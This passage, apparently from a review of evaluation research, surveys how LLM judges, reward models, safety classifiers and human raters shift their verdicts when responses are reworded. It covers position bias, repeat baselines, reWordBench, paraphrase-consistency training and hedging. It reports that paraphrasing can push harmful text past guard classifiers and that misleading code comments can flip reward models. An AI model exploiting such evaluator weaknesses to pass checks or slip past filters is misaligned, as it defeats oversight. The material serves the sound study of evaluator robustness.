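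A language model is easier to test because it has no memory of one version when given the other in a separate conversation. The tester can then compare its verdicts question by question.

### Choices, ties and ratings

Adding a tie option to a forced choice may not reveal when an evaluator is indifferent, because judges often don't use it. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, wrote responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well but differed in style, with some more assertive, wordier or more flattering. They told four open-weight judges to consider only how well each response followed the instructions, and allowed them to declare a tie. The judges did so in 2% to 7% of comparisons. When the same judges rated each response on its own from 1 to 7, they gave both responses in a pair the same rating 85% to 93% of the time.

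In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues rewrote only the losing response in each pair to give it one of these styles. The judges changed their preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, compared with 9% when the researchers used ratings. Jeong, Park and colleagues had already reported in *The Comparative Trap* (2024) that side-by-side comparison strengthens judges' liking for long answers and an authoritative tone.

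In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found a similar mismatch in two OpenAI models. Each model compared pairs of strong answers to 29 questions, 50 times per pair, and also rated each answer on its own on a ten-point scale. The average ratings within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet the models often picked a clear winner in the comparisons.

Ratings are not necessarily more accurate than comparisons, because a slight preference for one wording may be too small to move a rating by a whole point. Collecting both is best. Ratings help to show whether the wording changes the evaluator's assessment by much, while comparisons show which wording the evaluator prefers when the responses are otherwise similar. Developers also mostly use comparisons to train reward models, so comparisons are the better guide to what a reward model will learn.

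### Balancing position

A judge's verdict can depend on which response it reads first. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small open-weight judges gave the same verdicts when they judged 100 pairs again in the same order, but each changed between 19 and 47 of its 100 verdicts when the order was swapped. If the tester always put "90 of 100 patients recover" first, a judge that favours the first response would appear to prefer favourable wording.

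A tester can't correct for position bias with a published figure, because the bias varies with the task as well as the judge. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of Yagubyan's 29 questions. But when the same model compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it was biased towards the second summary in 273 cases and towards the first in 27. Each wording therefore has to come first in half the comparisons.

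Balancing stops position from imitating an effect of wording, but a strong position bias can still hide one. Suppose favourable wording adds 0.8 to a response's score and first place adds 3. Between two descriptions of the same treatment, the judge will pick the favourable one 98% of the time when it comes first and 10% of the time when it comes second. The average is 54%, compared with 69% for a judge without the position bias. The tester can recover the effect by converting each percentage p to log-odds:

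L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Taking the log-odds undoes the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model and gives the gap in scores. The two percentages correspond to gaps of 3.8 and −2.2, which average 0.8.

Some testers keep only the pairs in which both orders produce the same winner. As *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) points out, this filters out the instability but doesn't resolve it. One judge of edited images in that study reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the order changed and 10.5% when it saw the same order again, so the rule would discard most of its pairs. The discarded pairs are probably the close ones, where wording is most likely to matter.

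### Three measures of change

Returning to the 200 questions, suppose the tester puts the better treatment first in half of them and keeps each question's order the same in both versions. The judge picks the better treatment 160 times in version 1 and 140 times in version 2. Its verdict changes on 40 questions. In 30 of these it picks whichever treatment has the favourable wording, and in the other 10 it picks whichever has the unfavourable wording. These invented results give three measures:

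- The reversal rate is the share of questions on which the verdict changes, here 40 out of 200, or 20%.
- The signed shift is the net movement towards one kind of description. Here it is (30 − 10) / 200, or 10 percentage points, which is also the difference between 80% and 70%.
- The shift in log-odds is L(0.80) − L(0.70), or about 0.54.

If we treat the judge as a Bradley-Terry evaluator, the favourable wording raises the log-odds of choosing the better treatment in version 1 and lowers them by the same amount in version 2. The effect of the wording is therefore half the 0.54 difference between the two log-odds, or 0.27. The effect of the five extra recoveries is the average of the two log-odds, about 1.12, so the wording has roughly a quarter as much effect.

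Log-odds are useful because the same effect shifts a percentage less near the ends of the scale. A bonus of 0.8 in log-odds raises a share of 50% to 69%, but a share of 95% only to about 98%. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so testers commonly add half a verdict to each side before calculating them.

All these figures depend on the choice of questions. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that close pairs dominate overall measures of inconsistency, although they often matter least for recovering a ranking. A judge that often reverses its preference between recovery rates of 90% and 85% might never do so between 90% and 50%, so the tester should report close and distant pairs separately.

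The reversal rate doesn't measure direction. If 20 verdicts had changed each way, it would still be 20%, but the signed shift would be zero. To test for a directional shift, the tester takes only the 40 verdicts that changed and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly as 30 to 10. This would happen about 0.2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the imbalance. Testing whether 40 changes is unusually many requires a different comparison.

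### The repeat baseline

The tester also needs to show the judge each version a second time without changing anything, to measure how often the judge agrees with itself. This rate is called the repeat baseline. If the judge agrees with itself on 90% of identical items and 80% of reworded ones, the rewording accounts for 10 of the 20 points of disagreement. Without the baseline, the tester would attribute all 20 to the rewording.

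Baselines differ a good deal. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each of 50 comparisons, with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. On average, 6.4% of verdicts still changed, all of them in ten of the comparisons. Yagubyan's judges, which ran at a higher temperature, departed from their own majority verdict 13.6% of the time. The tester therefore has to measure the baseline with the same judge, settings and questions as the actual test.

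In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) studied judges that decide whether an AI agent has broken a written safety policy. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts after they subtracted a repeat baseline. Making the policy more lenient changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. This second test is needed because a judge that ignored the policy would pass the first. A similar check for treatments would keep the wording the same and make the recovery rates very different.

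Subtracting the baseline has a drawback, however. For a single question, let p be the probability that the judge picks the better treatment in version 1, and q the probability that it does so in version 2. If the verdicts are independent, then:

agreement across versions − average agreement with itself = −(p − q)²

This is the two-option case of a formula from Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*. A judge that always changes its verdict between versions has p = 1 and q = 0, and loses 100 points of agreement. A noisier judge with p = 0.79 and q = 0.43, the figures that the bonus of 0.8 produced in test B, agrees with itself 59% of the time within a version and 46% of the time across versions. The loss is only 13 points, although the chance of picking the better treatment fell by 36 points.

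Random inconsistency makes a judge look less sensitive to wording than it is, so Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a result if the judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. The signed shift is more robust, because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

### How many questions a test needs

By a standard rule, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 times its standard error. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.

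Suppose the tester expects the judge to disagree with itself on 10% of identical items and 20% of reworded ones. If these disagreements are independent, the difference between them has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.25 for each question. The number of questions needed to detect the ten-point difference is:

n = 2.8² × 0.25 / 0.10² = 196

The 200 questions are just enough. If the tester expects only 15% disagreement on reworded items, a difference of five points, the test needs about 680 questions. Weng and colleagues estimated that 300 cases would give them more than an 85% chance of detecting a five-point effect, using a more elaborate statistical model and three identical runs of each case.

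Repeating the same questions is a poor substitute for adding new ones, since ten verdicts about one illness provide little evidence about other illnesses. Weng et al. and Bellibatlu et al. both calculate their margins of error by resampling whole items, so repeated verdicts on one item don't count as independent evidence.

### JudgeSense: rewording the instruction

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu and colleagues used a repeat baseline to test 25 language-model judges on 880 items from existing datasets with human labels. They reworded the instruction to the judge but left the responses unchanged, so the study is not a redescription test. For example, they asked judges whether a statement was "factually correct" in one instruction and whether it was "accurate" in the other. Each judge saw every item twice under each of two instructions.

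For each task, the table shows how much lower agreement was across the two wordings than on identical repeats, averaged over the judges that met the 90% rule.

| Task | What the judge does | Judges averaged | Agreement lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Rates a summary from 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 |
| Factuality | Says whether a statement is correct | 24 | 5.7 |
| Preference | Picks the better of two responses | 20 | 4.5 |
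| Relevance | Picks the more relevant of two passages | 24 | 3.4 |

Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. A tester who compares ratings with choices should make a similar adjustment. Otherwise, ratings may seem more sensitive to wording only because they have more possible values.

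The researchers considered a loss of less than two points unimportant, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. They also treated judges from the same company as related evidence, because those models share training data and methods. On that basis, only the losses for coherence and factuality clearly exceeded the threshold. The smaller losses are not evidence of stability, because 36 of the 87 individual results that met the 90% rule came from tests too small to detect an effect of the size they reported.

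Subtracting the baseline can make a model look more stable when its ratings have become less consistent. When the researchers called Claude Haiku 4.5 directly, its coherence ratings matched 99.8% of the time under the same wording and about 79% of the time across wordings, a loss of 20.6 points. When they ran it through agent software that handled the items in batches of fifty, those rates fell to 68.4% and 56%, but the loss shrank to 12.4 points.

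*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that the effect of rephrasing a judge's prompt depends on what the judge is assessing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, five judge models averaged 0.69 when they assessed whether an answer was grounded in its source, but 0.26 when they assessed the overall quality of a dialogue.

An earlier version of *JudgeSense* had two serious faults, and the researchers withdrew it. It always put the correct response first, so a judge that answered "A" every time appeared perfectly consistent. One factuality instruction reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", so judges that answered correctly under both wordings looked inconsistent. The new version corrects both faults, but nobody has independently checked that the two instructions in each of its 40 pairs require the same judgment.

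### A preference for confident answers that may only break ties

In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) changed the responses themselves. They took 320 short factual questions and wrote four answers to each in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Two were correct and two incorrect, and one of each pair began with a hedge such as "I think". The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also received the correct answer for reference.

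The judge accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones when it graded answers one at a time. It then compared answers in pairs, in random order, and could declare a tie.

| Pair | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Assertive incorrect, hedged correct | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

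If we count the four ties in the first row as losses for the assertive answer, its share of wins corresponds to a score gap of ln(1,276 / 4), or about 5.8, under the Bradley-Terry model. This is about seven times the bonus of 0.8 that was enough to reverse the ranking of two treatments.

The other rows suggest that the judge may use confidence only to choose between two correct answers, like the evaluator who looks at the wording only when the recovery rates are equal. If assertive wording added 5.8 to any answer's score, the assertive answer should also win nearly every comparison between two incorrect answers, but the judge called 89% of those a tie. And when only the hedged answer was correct, it nearly always won. If the judge does follow this rule, the 5.8 reflects how consistently it does so, and doesn't measure how much accuracy it would give up for confidence.

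The experiment can't fully establish this, because the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer is so large. Confidence might still outweigh a smaller difference, such as five recoveries in a hundred. The single grades don't rule that out either, since a judge that can only mark an answer correct or incorrect can't show a mild preference for confident wording. Datta and Baitalik also suggest that assertive answers may look more like the short reference answers. They tested only one judge.

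A reward model trained only on the pairs in the first row would give confident wording a much higher score, and those pairs contain no evidence that correctness should take priority.

Datta and Baitalik nearly reached a different conclusion from a pilot with 80 answers to five questions. When the judge graded answers singly, it accepted 95% of correct assertive answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. If the pilot was balanced like the final benchmark, those figures represent 19 and 12 answers out of 20. Among the errors, the researchers found unnatural or ambiguous sentences, especially in Hindi, that the judge could plausibly have misread. After they rewrote the templates and added automatic checks, the gap in single grades disappeared. The judge preferred assertive answers in direct comparisons both before and after these changes.

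## Changes of wording that leave claims and confidence alone

A correct solution to an arithmetic problem stays correct if someone paraphrases it, puts the answer in a box or explains it at three times the length. Changes like these often alter how reward models rank two responses, sometimes enough to put a wrong answer above a right one. They should be the easiest changes for an evaluator to ignore, because they reword a response without adding hedges or removing facts.

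### Rewording the items in a benchmark

RewardBench is a collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and a reward model gets an item right if it scores the better response higher. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 transformations to these items and measured how far accuracy fell. Ideally a reward model would give a text nearly the same score before and after a change that preserves its meaning. Wu and colleagues mostly check a weaker condition, that the ranking stays the same:

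RM(x, y₊) > RM(x, y₋) exactly when RM(x′, y₊′) > RM(x′, y₋′)

Here RM is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, y₊ and y₋ are the better and worse responses, and a prime marks the transformed version. The weaker condition allows for changes that make a response uglier. Ten quotation marks on each side of a response don't alter its meaning, but an evaluator could reasonably deduct points for them. If both responses have them, the deductions should cancel out.

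The transformations fall into three groups:

- Controlled transformations use templates designed to keep the meaning. Some add quotation marks, spaces around punctuation or an empty phrase such as "and true is true". Others encode the prompt in a simple cipher, or paste the better response into the prompt with an instruction to ignore it.
- Naturalistic transformations imitate the noise in real inputs, and don't always keep the meaning. They include paraphrases, repeated translation into Spanish and back, typos, deleted words, and letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. In one example, converting the text to speech and back turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark".
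- Domain-targeted transformations apply to code, mathematics or safety items, and several preserve only the correct ranking. For example, compressing two Python programs leaves what they do unchanged but makes both harder to read. Others are closer to attacks, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the incorrect one.

The researchers tested seven reward models that output a score and three language models trained to name the better response. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of the reward models and one of the language models (Skywork-Critic) before and after some of the changes.

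| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Reward 27B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added quotation marks | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 79 → 77 | 95 → 95 |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 83 → 66 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Lookalike letters | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
| Swapped answer formats (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
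| "# bad" on both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 80 → 60 | 99 → 99 |
| "# bad" on correct, "# good" on incorrect | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |

Three of the four models did worse than guessing in the last row. But a comment that calls a program bad is a false claim about it, so adding one changes more than the wording. Adding the same comment to both programs is a fairer test, and only the 27B model lost much accuracy in that test.

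The paraphrase row is closest to a redescription test. Like the signed shift, a fall in accuracy is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. The Skywork 8B model was wrong on 9% of items before the paraphrase and 25% after it. Its ranking therefore changed on at least 16% of items, and on as many as 34% if it also corrected all its earlier mistakes. Random inconsistency can't explain these changes, because this kind of model always gives the same text the same score.

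However, some of the paraphrases may have changed more than the wording. The language model Llama 3 70B was instructed to keep the meaning completely the same when it paraphrased the prompts and responses, but the researchers checked only a small number by hand. In Belem and colleagues' tests, a later model of the same size, Llama 3.3 70B, often changed the level of certainty.

The results of swapping answer formats are harder to dismiss. In RewardBench's mathematics items, correct solutions always put the final answer in a box, and incorrect ones always put it under an "Answer" heading. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning or answers. Scores fell for correct solutions and rose for incorrect ones. The swap made the Skywork 8B model prefer the wrong answer on more than a fifth of these items, but it did not affect InternLM2.

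High accuracy on the original benchmark may therefore partly reflect familiarity with its formatting. Of the seven scoring models, the one with the highest original accuracy was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 transformations.

### Training paraphrases toward equal scores

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to be less sensitive to wording. They started with a dataset in which people had rated individual responses, had Llama 3 paraphrase each response, and added a second term to the usual training objective:

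loss = (RM(x, y) − s)² + α(RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²

Here s is the human rating of response y, and ỹ is the paraphrase. The first term pulls the score of the original towards the human rating, and the second pulls the scores of the original and the paraphrase together. The second term has weight α, which the researchers mostly set to 10. Suppose people rated a response 3, and the model scores the original 3.2 and its paraphrase 2.7. With α = 10, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 2.5, so training mainly reduces the gap between the two scores.

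The table compares a standard reward model with one trained this way. Each cell gives the standard model's figure first. A drop is the accuracy a model lost when the researchers transformed the items.

| Type of item | Original accuracy (%) | Transformed accuracy (%) | Drop, all changes (points) | Drop, paraphrases only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 15.3 → 7.9 | 5.0 → 1.4 |
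| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 16.6 → 8.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 9.2 → 5.8 | 11.8 → 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 20.7 → 15.8 | 4.9 → 5.5 |

The new term cut the drop in accuracy nearly in half on Chat Hard, where the responses differ only subtly. But about half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original items. On the safety items, the new model was less accurate both before and after the transformations. Wu and colleagues consider accuracy on transformed items the better measure of quality, because a model can do well on the originals by learning quirks such as the boxed answers. On the transformed items, the new model gained three to four points in three categories and lost two in safety, which its training data didn't explicitly cover.

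Training on paraphrases roughly halved the drop from other changes but, oddly, barely reduced the drop on Chat Hard paraphrases. Some paraphrases may have removed the subtle detail that made one response better, in which case training could not restore the original ranking.

A simpler method, which treats each paraphrase as another training example with the same human rating, helped less. The researchers also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and a language-model judge preferred the new model's picks to the standard model's in up to 59% of cases. The judge was the same Llama 3 model that wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers didn't check the result with human raters. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the new model's picks won 52% to 58% of the time in samples of 100 to 250, so the lowest figure could be due to chance.

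How a reward model computes its score also affects its sensitivity to wording. The usual kind computes a score from an internal representation of the whole response. An implicit reward model instead uses the probability that a language model assigns to the response:

score = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the probability after training, π_ref is the probability under a reference model, usually the same model before training, and β is a constant. A response scores well if training has made it more probable. But a language model assigns probabilities to particular sequences of words, so making one response more probable may not raise the score of a paraphrase, and may even lower it.

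Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same six language models on the same data. The implicit models were generally worse than the explicit ones at ranking paraphrased or translated responses, but did as well or better on unfamiliar subjects such as mathematics and code. Their weakness therefore seems specific to changes in wording.

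Reward models for robots also differ by design in how well they handle rewording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) kept a robot's behaviour the same and paraphrased its instruction. Two models trained to score robot behaviour were much steadier than general-purpose models, most of which were larger. Some models were accurate on average but changed their verdicts when the instruction was reworded, while others were consistently wrong.

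### Safety classifiers

Companies also use models to decide whether a chatbot's response is safe to show. These classifiers, often called guard models, give each response a probability of being safe, and typically block it if the probability is below 0.5. They judge one response at a time, so rewording a response can change whether it is blocked, even when there is no other response to compare it with.

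In an example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a classifier scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, so it would have blocked one refusal and allowed the other.

One study tested six open classifiers on paraphrases of texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements. At least one paraphrase received the opposite label for fewer than 1% of the originals that a classifier had scored as confidently safe (0.75 or above), but for 36% to 75% of those it had scored as confidently unsafe (0.25 or below), depending on the classifier. Changes from unsafe to safe are more worrying, because rewording a harmful response could let it through.

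These rates are not comparable with the reversal rates in the previous section, because a set of paraphrases counts as changed if even one label in it changes. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the label, a set of ten would contain at least one change 40% of the time. Round rates such as 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest that the unsafe group contained few originals.

Some of the paraphrases may also not mean the same as the originals. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both wrote them and checked whether they kept the meaning. When Pinneri and Louizos compared the model's checks with human ratings of similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning by their standard. Accepting only its most confident judgments raised this to 92%, but the model then missed most of the valid pairs.

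Some of the published examples clearly change the meaning. One turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the safety score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence allows authorised people in, so there is some reason for a classifier to score it differently. Scores also varied across two sets of 15 to 18 short refusals and agreements that people had written and checked, which is better evidence that wording affects the scores.

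Like Wu and colleagues, Pinneri and Louizos then trained the classifiers to score paraphrases alike. They set a single target score for each set of paraphrases and penalised the scores' average distance from it. Using the mean score as the target often produced the fewest label changes, apparently because it pushed all the scores upwards, towards safe, and a classifier that labels everything safe never changes its label. Some classifiers stopped rating anything as confidently unsafe, and accuracy on a separate safety benchmark fell.

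Their preferred target depends on how the scores are spread. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, it uses a low score, close to the main group, and if a few look much less safe, it uses a high one. Using this target cut the average rate of label changes by 45% to 81%. Accuracy rose for five classifiers and fell slightly for one. The benefit mostly carried over to styles that the classifiers hadn't seen in training, such as legal language and pirate talk. However, three of the six classifiers became less stable on confidently safe responses in these styles. The larger Granite Guardian had the largest increase in label changes, from 19% to 27%.

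Pinneri and Louizos also report that temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence, reduced label changes in ShieldGemma's ambiguous group from 50% to 3%. But it never moves a score across 0.5, so it can't have changed any label. The drop must come from responses moving into or out of the ambiguous group.

### Concise and verbose solutions

Reward models often favour long responses, but Reber and colleagues suggested that this may largely reflect other differences between long and short responses. School mathematics is useful for testing the effect of length because a tester can lengthen a solution without changing the answer.

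Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem in the GSM8K dataset 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model rewrote each correct solution with more explanation and the same answer, which brought the average to 477 words. Five reward models then compared each incorrect solution with the concise correct one and with the verbose one.

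Someone may reasonably prefer a short explanation to a long one, and Fein and colleagues allow a reward model to have preferences about length. They require only that length not make an incorrect solution beat a correct one, so a reward model should choose the correct solution equally often in both comparisons. The table shows how often each model chose the correct solution, in percent. The last column gives the result after a correction.

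| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when the two were about the same length. Its score of 83.7% on verbose solutions reflects a preference for long text rather than skill at mathematics. The four newer models penalised verbosity. Adding explanation to the correct solution made AllenAI-Llama-8B rate the incorrect one higher on at least a quarter of the problems.

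The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected it. Another possibility is that the added explanation sometimes contained mistakes, since a fairly small model wrote it. A mistake would justify a lower score, but not one below that of a solution with the wrong answer.

The experiment covers two of the four pairings in test B. If the researchers had also lengthened the incorrect solutions, DeBERTa would presumably have picked those over concise correct ones, and the newer models might have looked more accurate than they are.

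The correction works on the reward model's internal activations, the list of numbers from which it computes the score. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for verbose solutions, subtracted the average for concise ones and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p that roughly represents verbosity. They then removed the part of each activation h that lies along it:

h_corrected = h − (p · h)p

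This closed most of the gap for three of the four newer models and barely changed their accuracy on concise solutions. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. DeBERTa's apparent skill disappeared, as it should have.

In a more practical test, each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to new problems, and the correction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Verbosity probably matters less in this test because few solutions are nearly three times as long as their rivals. The researchers also used the method on hedged answers, where changing the wording also changes how confident the answer sounds.

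### Human ratings

There is less evidence about people. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score AI responses during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than comparing responses.

The PluriHarms researchers found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent and that the same annotators had rated. Of the 281 pairs of ratings, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

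| Pair of prompts | Annotators | Average ratings | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

Only the reactor pair shows a clear shift in one direction. Ratings of the app prompts differed by large amounts just as often, but the differences cancelled out. Some of these differences may be inconsistency that would have appeared even with identical prompts, but PluriHarms has no repeated prompts to measure that baseline.

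The pairs are also not exact paraphrases. Only one of the app prompts specifies that the weaknesses should not be exploited. One Goldman Sachs prompt is about the degrees that senior executives commonly hold, and the other is about where the chief executive studied. The two are equivalent only in that neither seems harmful. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same friendly reply to "Hello". The researchers attribute more than half of the cases to annotators who had no real preference. Ratings can therefore differ widely without any rewording. But these cases can't be used to estimate how much ratings usually vary between exact repeats, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

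In a follow-up survey, 15 participants each rated two pairs of reworded PluriHarms prompts. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between versions, but the shift was statistically significant for only one of the two pairs. Two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more. The survey also included items based on PRISM, but in the published example the AI response is identical in both versions and only the question changes, from how much the participant likes the answer to how much they prefer it.

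In the study, filtering out annotators classed as inconsistent flipped the majority's harmful-or-not label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. This doesn't show an effect of wording, because the filter compares how much an annotator's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who thinks some self-harm prompts are dangerous and others are helpful would score high on this measure without being inconsistent.

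The annotators who varied less also rated prompts as more harmful, by about 13 points on average, so removing the others would probably change some labels. The result shows that the choice of annotators affects the majority label, but it does not show that rewording a prompt would affect it.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study in which people compared reworded AI responses directly. They used Reber and colleagues' double-rewrite method to make pairs that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. There were 100 pairs for each feature. Three people judged each pair, for 1,500 judgments in all, and the majority decided the winner. Four reward models and three language-model judges compared the same pairs.

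The models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average. Reward models disagreed more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness, which they favored much more than people did. But several of these features change what a response claims. In the researchers' examples, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day. The vague answer leaves out how exercise lowers the risk of diabetes, so people who prefer the specific one are responding to its content.

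List formatting is the clearest example of the five, because a numbered list can contain the same claims as a sentence. The models preferred the list 89.5% of the time, and reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs, so people must usually have preferred it too. In data used to train the reward models, when only one of two responses had a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time.

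A list may be easier to read, which is a reasonable way to choose between two responses with the same content. Neither response in these pairs was more accurate, so we can't tell from the study whether people would accept a worse answer to get a list.

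## Changes in expressed confidence and hedging

Unlike list formatting, a hedge usually changes what a response asserts. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. "They are safe together" treats the matter as settled, while "I'm about 70% sure they are safe together" leaves a 30% chance that they aren't. An evaluator may prefer one response because they think it is more accurate. That preference needn't violate description invariance, because the two responses express different probabilities.

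### What an honest hedge is worth

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures how accurate a stated probability turns out to be. It is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the assistant states a probability q, the expected score is:

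p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

When p is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.30 for stating certainty (q = 1) and 0.21 for stating 70%. The assistant can't avoid the 0.21, which comes from its real uncertainty. The other 0.09 comes from overstating its confidence. The assistant therefore gets the lowest average penalty by stating the true probability.

The Brier score penalises overstatement and understatement equally. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses a scoring scheme in which an assistant also scores best by stating the true probability, but overconfidence is penalised less than underconfidence.

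Many users need the opposite. Suppose the user gains 1 if the advice is right and loses 4 if it is wrong, and acts only on confident advice. Acting on the answer is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0, so the hedge saves this user 0.5. In general, acting pays only if:

p > loss / (gain + loss)

The threshold here is 80%. If the answer were 90% likely to be right, acting on it would be worth 0.5, and a hedge that discouraged the user from acting would do harm.

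Three kinds of comparison therefore need separate treatment:

- Synonymous hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but" and "I'm not certain, but", express about the same doubt in different words. They come closest to a redescription pair.
- Sometimes the evaluator already knows whether the answer is right, like the judge in the multilingual benchmark that had the correct answer for reference. The hedge then gives the evaluator no information about correctness, though it could still affect a user who doesn't know the answer.
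- Responses that state different probabilities are different forecasts, and the evaluator has good reason to prefer the more accurate one.

### Early evidence of a penalty on hedges

An evaluator who prefers confident answers may also be mistaken about the facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or "cautious, defensive and uncertain". One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the outputs, a second rated overall quality and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers themselves also checked 300 outputs for each type of error.

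In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive outputs. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious outputs than in outputs written without any instruction about tone, but the crowdworkers reported more. The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so the experiment changed more than the tone. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, but the researchers note that good responses may seem more assertive to people because they are good.

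A preference for confident answers could be a liking for certainty or a dislike of doubt. To separate the two, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) searched public preference datasets for hedges and for expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen responses and 5.02% of rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95% against 2.72%). When annotators compared plain text directly with text containing either kind of expression, they chose the plain text more often. They seem to have penalised hedges without rewarding extra certainty.

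These differences are small, and answer quality may explain some of them. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, while hedged answers were right 32% of the time. If hedged responses in the preference datasets were also wrong more often, annotators had good reason to reject them.

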